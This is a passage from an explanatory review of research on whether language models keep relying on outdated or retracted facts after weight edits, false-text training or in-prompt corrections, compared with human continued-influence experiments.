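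The researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and orders them by size. They expected to find the edit among the largest pieces, because it has to be strong to override what the model learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost identical to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. They removed between one and 15 of the largest pieces and checked whether the model's next word matched its original one. The table gives the best result for each model over 310 ROME edits.

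| Model | Pieces removed | Original next word restored (percent) | New fact still given (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 62.9 | 27.4 |

The unedited model's next word isn't always the old fact. One edit made the model output that the television show *Last Comic Standing* was released on MTV, but the unedited model had continued the sentence with "DVD in the US". Still, most of the model's pre-edit knowledge was clearly recoverable from the edited weights.

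So the old fact is still stored, but that doesn't mean the model uses it. With the edit in place, the model gives the new fact when asked, and nobody removes parts of its weights in normal use.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

In superficial editing, the old answer returns without any further change to the weights. Xie and colleagues put one of three kinds of text before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as whether Joe Biden is the president. With Llama 3 edited by ROME, the old answer came back in 55 percent of the preselected test cases after the summary, 62 percent after the repeated answer, and 38 percent after the question.

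All three kinds of text also contain the old answer, so a model that outputs "Joe Biden" after processing one of them may be recalling the old fact or just repeating a name from the text.

The researchers traced the reversal through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which word the model would choose if it stopped there. The added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, at the subject's name, but the old answer overtook it only in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) added the old answer there.

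Xie and colleagues then switched off the output of those heads. In Llama 3 edited by ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57 to 36 percent, while the new answer's rose only from 16 to 21 percent. Across three models and two editing methods, switching off the heads lowered the old answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points.

The heads therefore help cause the reversal, but they could do so either by retrieving a stored fact or by copying a name from the prompt. Testing a third name would help separate these explanations. If "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" made the model answer "Angela Merkel" just as often, the effect would be copying. The existing experiment shows that an edit is easy to override when the prompt contains the old answer. It is weaker evidence than the reversal study that the model still stores the old fact.

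### One two-hop question, layer by layer

Better evidence that models use the old fact comes from questions that never mention it. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, already an old model at the time. In their example, the model is edited to change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. It then has to complete the sentence "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

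The researchers used the logit lens on unedited models to see when each part of the answer appears at the last word of such questions. Applied to this example, their averages suggest the following sequence:

1. The early layers process "Barcelona" and recall that it is in Spain. The edit has no effect here, because its key belongs to "Spain", a word that isn't in the question.
2. "Spain" becomes clearest at the last word in layers 15 to 17.
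3. The MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 21 use "Spain" to retrieve its capital. The editors changed only earlier layers, so these still supply "Madrid".
4. The final answer, "Madrid", is clearest in layers 21 to 24.

The order matters because the edited layers have already run by the time the model identifies the country as Spain. The opposite case is "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". This prompt mentions Spain directly, so the edited early layers can supply "Hartford", and the later layers only have to find Hartford's mayor.

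To test whether the middle step contributes to the answer, Zhang and colleagues weakened the signal for the connecting word ("Spain" in this example) at different layers. The probability of the final answer dropped most when they weakened it in layers 17 to 19. Weakening the signal for an unrelated word made no significant difference.

They then edited GPT-J with PMET, a refinement of MEMIT. The model answered 64.3 percent of the two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain, but only 2.9 percent when it came second.

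Unlike most benchmark studies, this study also reports how often the model gave the old answer. This table gives percentages for a larger set of questions with two to four hops.

| Where the edited fact falls in the chain | Old answer, before → after the edit | New answer, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 38.4 → 23.6 | 6.0 → 12.1 |
| Late | 44.3 → 41.9 | 7.0 → 6.5 |

Editing a fact had little effect when the model needed that fact late in a chain of reasoning. Using a chain of thought barely changed how often the model gave the old answer, which it still did in 43.2 percent of these cases. On a related set of questions, the same editing method produced the new fact for 88 percent of direct prompts.

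An edited model answers "Madrid" to a question that mentions neither Madrid nor Spain, which is the clearest sign in these studies that it still uses the old fact. Alternatively, the model may have learned a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid. The experiment on the connecting word counts against this as a general explanation, though it may hold for some questions. As in most editing benchmarks, the old fact is also the true one.

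If later layers hold a second copy of the fact, editing them too should help. Zhang and colleagues made a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop sentence instead of the usual simple one. Old answers in the late cases fell from 41.9 to 24.3 percent, and new ones rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent. Most of the gain required both changes. On a smaller test set, PMET alone scored 15.9 percent, using a two-hop sentence in the early layers scored 15.1, adding an edit with a simple sentence in the deeper layers scored 17.7, and the full method scored 28.4. But the researchers built the two-hop sentences from the benchmark's own facts, so the gain could be smaller on questions they had not prepared for.

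### The same fact at different depths

He and colleagues tested the account more directly in January 2026 by using ROME to place the same kind of edit at different depths in GPT-J. They asked 240 questions that needed the edited fact in the first reasoning step and 359 that needed it in the second. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layer edited | Fact needed first: direct question | Fact needed first: two-hop question | Fact needed second: direct question | Fact needed second: two-hop question |
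|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Early edits work better for facts the model uses first, and late edits work better for facts it uses second. The raw scores understate the second pattern because late edits often fail even on the direct question. Dividing the two-hop score by the direct score roughly corrects for this. For facts used second, this ratio rises from about 5 percent at layer 5 to about 36 percent at layer 20. For facts used first, it falls from about 31 to 10 percent.

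No single layer works well for both kinds of question. When the researchers put copies of the edit in six layers, the score on questions that need the edited fact second rose to 39.8 percent. But on a separate test, the share of neighboring facts left intact fell from 76 percent with one edited layer to 17 percent with six, and the model's text became repetitive.

Depth also doesn't explain why a model with an early edit correctly answers only 28.3 percent of the questions that need the edited fact first. Part of the reason is that the edit is too strong, so the model often stops at the intermediate answer ("Eiffel Tower"). When He and colleagues excluded the intermediate answer from the options, the edited model's correct answers rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model's rose only from 121 to 125.

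He and colleagues suggest that ROME overrides the old fact without erasing it, which fits their earlier finding that the old answer often stays among the model's ten most likely next words. This is evidence that the model still stores the old fact. Their two-hop scores count only correct answers, so they show where an edit can take effect, but not how often the model uses the old fact where it can't.

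The layers differ in newer models. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared individual neurons, the small units that make up an MLP, in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They describe "query neurons", which respond to the connecting word and activate "value neurons" that carry the next piece of the answer. Switching off the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 or 18 of GPT-J reduced its performance on two-hop questions by 46 and 62 percent respectively. In Qwen3-8B, the two groups are in deeper layers and closer together, sometimes in the same layers, and their positions change with the subject of the question. So newer models also seem to work in successive steps, but an editor can't assume that the second step always happens in layers 17 to 21.

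### The diagnosis of obsolete paths

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, from April 2026, attributes the failure to "obsolete reasoning paths" that the model still follows after an edit has updated the stored fact. The researchers looked for these paths in GPT-2 Large. They took a two-hop question, such as who is the head of state of the football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and replaced Santos with Lionel Messi. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change in the answer. They call the set of most important connections a circuit.

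Across 100 two-hop questions, the components that mattered most were MLPs in layers 0 to 10 at the start, then a group in layers 17 to 22, and then attention and MLPs in layers 29 to 35. For one question, about the language associated with the maker of the game *Crysis 2*, the two-hop circuit used components in the middle and later layers that the circuit for the second fact alone did not. An edit that targets only the parts active in a direct question could easily miss these extra components.

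The circuits fit the account from GPT-J, but they describe how a model answers two-hop questions in general. The analysis doesn't trace an edited model giving an old answer. "Obsolete" is therefore an inference from the location of the extra components and the low scores of edited models. After editing with ROME, for example, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5 percent of direct questions correctly and 12.5 percent of multi-hop ones.

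The researchers also tested their diagnosis by training only the parts of the model in the circuit. In GPT-2 Large, this raised the multi-hop score to 50.4 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for a similar method applied to the whole model. The result supports the claim that the circuit matters, but they found each circuit with a multi-hop prompt built from the original facts, so they knew in advance which chain of reasoning the edit would need to support. Like most benchmark scores, these scores also can't show whether the wrong answers came from the old fact.

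### An edited fact beside an ordinary one

Jeong and colleagues asked whether a model holds an edited fact in the same way as one it learned in training. They compared how the model arrives at the same answer for both kinds of fact. If an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to London, for example, they would compare how the model arrives at "London" for the tower with how it does so for the city that the River Thames flows through.

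The researchers applied the logit lens to 1,000 edits. For ordinary facts, the probability of the answer built up gradually from layer to layer. For edited facts, it rose abruptly in the middle layers and then leveled off. The hidden states for edited facts also diverged from those for ordinary facts, starting in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the edit acts as a shortcut to the word "London" and bypasses the model's usual way of reaching an answer.

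That is plausible, because ROME searches for whatever value makes the new word most likely, whether or not the result resembles ordinary recall. The comparison shows that the model stores the new fact differently, but it doesn't measure the old answer, so it doesn't show whether "Paris" survives or has any effect.

It is also unclear how much the difference matters for reasoning. Jeong and colleagues added a term to ROME's search that pulls the edited fact toward the hidden states of ordinary facts with the same answer. In GPT-J, this raised accuracy from 32.4 to 37.0 percent on questions that require reasoning with the new fact. The gain is small either because the shortcut causes little of the failure or because the added term removes little of the shortcut.

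### Predicting which related facts will change

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which related facts an edit will affect. Their measure compares gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. If two facts have similar gradients, a change to the weights should affect both similarly.

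For an original fact x and a related fact y, each with a question q and an answer a, gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. Under the benchmark's rules, his language should then change from English to Arabic. A high similarity between the gradients for the original citizenship and language facts would predict that the edited model makes this change.

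Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, then tested them on questions from Cohen and colleagues' ripple-effect benchmark. Gradient similarity correlated strongly with success on the related questions, with a correlation of up to 0.85, but it did not correlate significantly for questions whose answers should stay the same. The results formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between the clusters, and it could be weaker among successful edits alone.

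An edit can spread to prompts with similar gradients even when the new answer is wrong for them. "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" have very similar gradients, and after the edit the models completed both with "Syria". The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks, and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradient similarity between Chinese and English versions of the same fact was close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

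Qin and colleagues say that their evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that many failures on downstream questions may not involve reasoning from the old fact. If the weights behind "DiCaprio speaks English" have little in common with those behind his citizenship, the model probably learned his language separately, so an edited model that still says "English" is recalling a fact that the edit didn't change. Low similarity doesn't prove this for any particular question, but it is a reason not to treat every unchanged answer as evidence that the old fact still influences the model.

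### Inside a model trained on false text

These edits all quickly changed a few weights or a limited part of the network. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) instead studied false statements introduced through further training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on many restatements of 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of the text that gave a false answer (the tiger instead of the cheetah).

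When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half the text was false, and to above 55 percent when nine tenths or more was false. For any one fact, a model's preference for the true answer usually held steady over a long stretch of training and then suddenly flipped.

In the 3-billion-weight model, most of the change appeared in the last dozen or so of its 36 layers, though the location varied by question. When the competing answers were zebra and okapi, the model favored the false one from layer 9. When they were cheetah and tiger, it favored the true answer until layer 26, then switched to the false one.

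The cheetah example suggests that the model still stores some of the old fact and that later layers override it. The logit lens is imperfect, though, because it reads a middle layer as if it were the last, and a slight lean toward "cheetah" could have other causes. The model's final answer is "tiger", so any remaining trace of the true fact does not determine the answer.

Churina and colleagues also used activation patching, which copied hidden states from a model without the false training into the falsely trained one. Patching the late layers worked best, restoring the true answer in at most 56.8 percent of cases. The states copied at those layers already carry the right answer from the other model, so patching helps locate the change but can't show that the falsely trained model retains the true fact.

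The patches had less effect on facts for which the model more strongly preferred the false answer. The correlation between the strength of that preference and the patch's effect was −0.58 in the smallest model and −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model. This may mean that firmly learned falsehoods are also harder to correct by training, but Churina and colleagues did not retrain the models on the true answers.

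## Corrections given in the prompt or the conversation

A prompt can reproduce the fire experiment more closely than any change to a model's weights can. It can present a claim, then a message that withdraws it, then a question that depends on it. The matched control is also easy to create, because an experimenter can delete the claim and give the same model everything else. Yet no published study appears to have given a language model both the warehouse fire messages, or an equivalent story, and a control version that never mentions the paint and gas cylinders. Each existing experiment reproduces part of that design.

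They also differ in where the old information comes from. In the fire story, it comes from an earlier message in the same text. The warehouse is fictional, so unless the model was trained on the psychology papers about it, its weights hold nothing about the closet. When a prompt changes the capital of France to London, as in the in-context edits of RippleEdits, the old capital comes from the weights, and the prompt need not mention it. Deleting text from the prompt can remove old information that came from that text, but not information in the weights.

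### A reading that the sentence itself rules out

The experiment with the most careful controls concerns grammar. A reader of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first assumes that the man hunted the deer, then has to give up that reading at "ran". Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, placed such sentences before an unrelated fragment, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". If the abandoned reading still influences the model, the model should be more inclined to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed".

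A missing comma or a particular verb could have the same effect, so Ding compared four versions of the first sentence.

| Version | First sentence | Comma | Verb can take an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | No | Yes |
| B | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No | No |
| C | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | Yes |
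| D | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | No |

Let each letter stand for the log odds that the model treats the baby as an object after reading that version. The influence of the abandoned reading is then

(A − B) − (C − D)

Subtracting B removes the effect of the missing comma, and subtracting C − D removes the effect of the verb. Only version A leads the reader to a wrong reading and then rules it out.

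The result was positive in all 22 models that Ding tested on the main set of sentences and averaged 0.72, which multiplies the odds by about two (e^0.72). This was 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the deer is the object, so ruling out that reading removed only about a quarter of its influence. The influence was much weaker on a second measure, the model's surprise when a later sentence of the same kind turned out not to have an object. It averaged 0.05 on that measure and was negative in some models, because they had also adapted toward the corrected structure.

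The effect occurs partly because a model computes the hidden states for each word when it reads that word and does not revise them. It therefore computes the states for "the deer" before it reads "ran". When Ding replaced those states, almost all of the influence disappeared in the models with 32 and 70 billion weights. The states after "ran" reflected the corrected reading, but the models still used the earlier states when processing later text.

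Ding also tested a case closer to a retraction, in which a later sentence corrects an ordinary statement. The old value still affected later predictions in eight of nine models. In most of those eight, the effect came through states computed after the statement, so the explanation for the hunting sentence does not directly apply. These effects are changes in probabilities, which can be too small to change an answer.

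### One value after another

In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied facts that change many times within one prompt. Their lists pair a cue with a series of values, such as the successive presidents of Italy, and the model has to give the first value and the latest. In one set, the cues and values are random English words, so nothing the model learned in training favors any of the answers.

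As these random lists grew from 32 to 512 updates, the models still recalled the first value well but got worse at giving the latest. The gap widened quickly up to 128 updates and then leveled off. Text alone, without stored knowledge, can therefore make a model miss an update. But the two models that the researchers examined closely made different kinds of errors. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, tended to go back to earlier values. Qwen2.5, with seven billion, gave values from near the end of the list but also often gave answers that were not on it, which looks more like losing track of the list than returning to old information.

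The pattern also appeared in 164 histories of real facts, which averaged just under nine values each. Llama 3.1 gave the first value correctly 96.3 percent of the time and the latest 75.6 percent. The researchers then told it to mark the earlier values as obsolete, which is the closest thing to a retraction in this study. Accuracy on the latest value rose only to 76.8 percent, or about two more correct answers. Telling the model to treat the values as a chain of updates raised accuracy to 84.8 percent.

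These are all direct questions, so a wrong answer means that the model failed to pick out the new value, not that it identified the new value and still reasoned from the old one. The earlier values were also true in their time. Alcide De Gasperi had been president, whereas the correction in the fire story says that the paint was never in the closet.

### When the user corrects a misunderstanding

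Users can also correct a model's wrong assumption about a request. For example, a user asks for help with a memo for tomorrow's review, and the model assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem to establish why a rollout failed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, built 290 writing, planning and coding tasks of this kind and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each final answer met the clarified request and how much the answer retained from the mistaken assumption.

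The researchers presented the same information in different orders. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

Putting the ambiguous request before the clarification, rather than after it, lowered success by 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 points for Flash. A simple preference for the latest message would have had the opposite effect, because the clarification came last in the version with the lowest scores. Lin and colleagues do not rule out other effects of order. They also note that traces of the earlier reading did not follow the same pattern in both models.

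The next table breaks down the results by task type. The first two columns of figures come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The last two come from a separate test of whether the model acknowledged the correction and whether it changed its answer.

| Task | Success (percent) | Trace score | Acknowledged (percent) | Revised (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3 | 0.125 | 84.0 | 94.3 |
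| Planning | 37.5 | 0.141 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| Coding | 24.4 | 0.256 | 93.5 | 86.4 |

Coding answers retained about twice as much of the earlier reading as writing answers did. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, such as its interfaces and data formats, where a local change can't remove it. But traces of the earlier reading don't explain most of the failures. If the judge scored in whole numbers, the mean score of 0.256 implies that at most 26 percent of coding answers had any trace, while 76 percent failed.

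In coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5 percent of corrections and revised 86.4 percent of their answers, so in at least 7.1 percent of cases they acknowledged the correction but didn't revise the answer. This resembles the reader who can report the retraction and still blames the gas cylinders. In writing tasks, models revised more often than they acknowledged, so we can't tell from the totals whether any such cases occurred.

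In a small final test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the trace score fell from 0.100 to zero. These percentages would fit 40 trials per condition, with 11 successes instead of 7. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the test as a check on their explanation, not a general solution.

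All of this concerns a misread request. The user never said that the memo was for a board meeting, so there was no false claim to retract, and the model may never have settled on the wrong reading. The order of the messages clearly matters, but the study can't show how models treat a claim that someone states and then withdraws.

### Mentioning withdrawn material and using it

Traces of withdrawn material can also appear because the model reports the correction. For example, an assistant asked to remove a password from some code might delete the password but repeat it in a comment. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) compared requests that withdrew an item with matched requests that ruled out the same item from the start. The models' output mentioned the removal or exclusion in 64.6 percent of cases after a withdrawal and in 35.6 percent of control cases.

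That control resembles the readers who first learned of the paint and gas cylinders from the retraction. Naming something in order to exclude it accounted for more than half of the mentions. After a withdrawal, only 3.1 percent of outputs kept the withdrawn item in their content, outside any statement excluding it. A scorer who counted every reference to the withdrawn material as continued influence would therefore greatly overestimate that influence. Lin and colleagues may have had this problem when they asked models to list several possible readings, which raised the trace score from 0.177 to 1.029.

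Models also use information after stating reasons to discount it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) closely examines 48 chains of thought from models that had read a passage before making a decision. All 48 used the passage to support a recommendation, and 25 did so after an explicit warning about its limits. In one, the model noted that the passage showed only a correlation, then relied on it to recommend publishing a text after a single proofread. The 48 examples were not a random sample, and the passages were weak evidence rather than retracted claims. But the examples show that a model's stated reservation about information is poor evidence that the model has stopped relying on it.

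### False equations in math problems

In another group of experiments, the prompt contains a falsehood and the weights hold the correct information. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added false equations to 400 math questions that imitated common human errors, such as using the wrong operation. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. In one condition, they told the model to correct any misinformation it found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models.

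| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion weights | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Telling the models to correct the misinformation helped the larger Llama and GPT-4o mini, but neither recovered fully, and the other two models did worse. In the researchers' main breakdown, models given this instruction corrected the misinformation accurately in 48.25 percent of cases, made a faulty or incomplete correction in 34.75 percent, and attempted none in 17 percent. By a separate measure, they followed the misinformation in 31 percent of cases.

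The researchers describe these as cases in which the models had the correct knowledge, but they checked this by asking each question only once. When they asked the same questions again without any false equations, the smallest Llama got 28 percent wrong and Mixtral 23 percent, so some of these models' earlier right answers must have been lucky. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4o mini, which got only 2 percent wrong the second time and whose accuracy still fell by about 10 points when the false equations were present.

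In this design, the model receives only a general instruction to look for errors and no retraction of any specific equation, so it may follow a false equation because it did not detect the error. In a second experiment, which comes closer to a retraction, Feng and colleagues wrote an accurate correction into the first step of the model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. The last column of this table is calculated from the percentage gains they report.

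| Llama 3.2 | No false equations | False equations | False equations, then an accurate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 71.7 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 3 billion weights | 88.3 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| 11 billion weights | 88.4 | 38.3 | 77.2 |

The two larger models recovered most of their lost accuracy but remained 11 and 18 points below their scores without the falsehood, while the smallest recovered little. Few other experiments that put a falsehood in the prompt also include an accurate correction, a downstream task and a baseline without the falsehood. The baseline is not fully matched, however, because its questions had no inserted step, and a first step that the model did not write could lower accuracy by itself.

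Corrections in the first tenth of the reasoning helped most. Later ones helped less, probably because the model had already built further steps on the error. For the smallest Llama, a correction after the first tenth could be worse than no correction. Training GPT-4o mini to correct errors in its first step, together with the instruction, almost closed the gap. It then scored 95.7 percent with or without the false equations.

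### False facts that the model attributes to the prompt

When unmodified models go along with a false fact in the prompt, they almost always cite the prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger counted only the answers that act on the fact without citing it. They call the share of such answers the belief rate. For unmodified Qwen3-8B, it was 0.09 on simple questions. They also trained a version of the model to accept any fact placed inside a tag in its prompt. Its belief rate for facts it had not seen in training rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

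Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to look inside the models and count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the lens's output. These words appeared much more often when the original model processed a false fact than when its prompt contained no such fact. After training, they appeared about as rarely for a false fact in the tag as for a true one.

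For most of this comparison, the original model read answers written by the trained model, since it would not have written them itself. That could have made the falsehood more obvious, but the results were similar when the researchers compared only how the models processed the prompt. An unmodified model can therefore follow a false statement while its hidden states represent it as false. If the fire story were given in a prompt, a model that blamed the gas cylinders might likewise be following the story as it understood it, without any belief about what was in the closet. Asking the model where its information came from would help to distinguish this from belief.

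### Correct facts that the weights lack

Putting the correct fact in the prompt leaves any error in the model's weights. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 questions divided equally among chains of recent facts from Wikidata, programming tasks and math problems. They first broke each question into the facts it required and asked the model about each fact ten times. If the model's most common answer was not correct, they counted the fact as unknown and supplied it with the full question.

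An answer passed the strictest test only if it was correct and its reasoning contained every necessary fact. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, first without the missing facts and then with them.

| Model | Wikidata chains | Programming | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
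| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

The small Qwen model used the new facts very well on the Wikidata questions, while a much larger Llama model hardly used them at all. So neither stored knowledge nor the prompt overrides the other as a general rule. The researchers emphasize that supplying facts sometimes made performance worse, but the small declines in this table are well within the margin of error. The clearer declines came from more complicated methods, such as one that splits the question into parts and looks up a fact for each.

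Many of the programming failures had little to do with old information. With longer reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini included every required fact in 77.0 percent of its programming answers, but only 40.6 percent passed the full test, since a program can call all the right functions and still not work.

Extra text in the prompt also interfered with the small Qwen model, whose score on the Wikidata questions fell from 83.6 to 22.2 percent when the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one. The weights and the questions were the same in both cases, so stored knowledge can't account for the drop. GPT-4.1 mini scored 70.8 percent in both cases.

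TRACK describes the supplied facts as conflicting with the model's knowledge, but its test shows only that the model did not usually give the right answer. The model might have had an outdated answer, such as Rishi Sunak for the British prime minister, or no settled answer. Many of the Wikidata facts were newer than the models' training data. To measure interference from the weights, researchers would have to select questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer and count how often that answer reappeared in its reasoning after the correct fact was supplied.

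### Taking the earlier answer away

In an ordinary conversation, the two sources often act together, because a model's wrong answer stays in the chat and whatever produced it is still in the weights. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) studied this situation in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again with its first answer still in the chat.

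When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a correct answer 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent when the peers disagreed. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected an error 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.7 percent. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because in the mixed group three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. That baseline already helped models correct their errors and encouraged models that were right to keep their answers. Without the baselines, the figures are 62.9 and 51.5 percent, and the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Qwen2.5 showed no such gap, following unanimous peers to the wrong answer 95.5 percent of the time and to the right one 98.2 percent.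 The peers also gave no reasons, so their agreement was a model's only reason to follow them.

Removing a model's first answer can show whether a repeated error comes from the conversation or the weights. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 had repeated when asked again. Asking the same questions in a new chat, without the earlier answers, corrected none of them. These errors must have come mainly from the weights, though Tran had selected them for being persistent.

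Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent of the 81, depending on the wording. In Tran's wider tests, telling a model it was wrong without offering a replacement made its answers less stable but rarely made them right. However, the model may have repeated the supplied answer without learning anything. On two other sets of questions, 70 to 91 percent of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 copied the user's words exactly. Tran did not ask downstream questions, which would have shown whether the models could use the answer as well as repeat it.

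*Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether models retain information they appear to have abandoned. The models answered questions that depend on a connecting fact, then gave in to a majority that disagreed. Researchers could still read the original connecting fact from the hidden states of all four models, even after hiding the model's earlier answer. Researchers could also read it in models that had never given an answer, so the weights and the question were enough to produce it.

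The visible answer contributed to the signal in Qwen3.5-4B, where hiding it substantially reduced the signal. In Llama, hiding it made the signal stronger. Both sources can therefore be active at once, in proportions that vary by model. However, a model does not necessarily use a readable fact, and these models had already accepted the majority's answer.

Deleting the earlier text can also fail when that text was the only source of the information. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), a model read ten comments about a case and passed its judgment and reasons to a second model, which passed its own to a third. The third model's prompt did not include the comments, but its judgment still showed about half of the shift they had caused in the first model's judgment. Only 4.9 percent of the first model's written reasons repeated a claim from the comments.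 The rest were just more negative in tone, so someone later retracting the comments' claims would have found almost nothing in the reasons to correct.

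## What makes a correction last

A plain retraction leaves the explosions and fumes in the fire story without a cause. Readers may go back to the paint and gas cylinders because nothing else in the story explains as much. Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this idea in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* by offering readers a different cause. Other psychologists have tried reminders, warnings and explanations of the original mistake. Language model researchers have mostly tried other remedies, such as more varied training text and practice at using the new fact.

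### Another cause for the fire

In the first of two experiments, 61 students read about a fire that may have started in a closet. Some read that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and half of these students later read a correction. The rest read that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold these materials.

Students gave an average of 3.88 answers that fitted the paint explanation when nothing corrected it, 3.40 after a correction, and 1.13 when the paint was in the store. Four in five students who read about the store could say what it sold, but they rarely used those materials to explain the fire. Merely reading about paint doesn't seem to be enough to make people blame it. Connor Desai and Reimers found in 2018 that people mention the paint even if they first read about it in the retraction, which fits, because that retraction placed the paint in the closet,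 where it could have caused the fire.

The second experiment, with 81 students, added signs of arson. After learning that the closet was empty, some students read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table gives the average number of answers or references per student.

| What the students read | Answers fitting the paint explanation | Answers fitting arson | Direct references to the paint or cylinders |
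|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, never any paint | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction barely changed the students' explanations. When the correction also gave arson as the replacement cause, students blamed the paint in only half an answer more, on average, than students who had never read about paint. But they still mentioned the paint and cylinders almost as often as before.

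The two measures differ because they count different things. An answer counted as fitting the paint explanation if it blamed carelessness or mentioned the closet, so even students who never read about paint scored 2.10. The count of direct references also covered a test in which students wrote down everything they remembered, so a student could mention the cylinders without blaming them.

Only 75 percent of the students who read about arson recalled the correction, compared with 95 percent of those who read the plain correction, so better memory for it can't explain the benefit. Competition between answers might explain it. A student who blames arson for the explosions has less reason to mention paint, whether or not the claim about paint was retracted. Johnson and Seifert had no group that read about both causes without a correction, so their experiment can't separate the effect of filling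 the gap left by the correction from the effect of adding a competing explanation.

### Repeating the claim while correcting it

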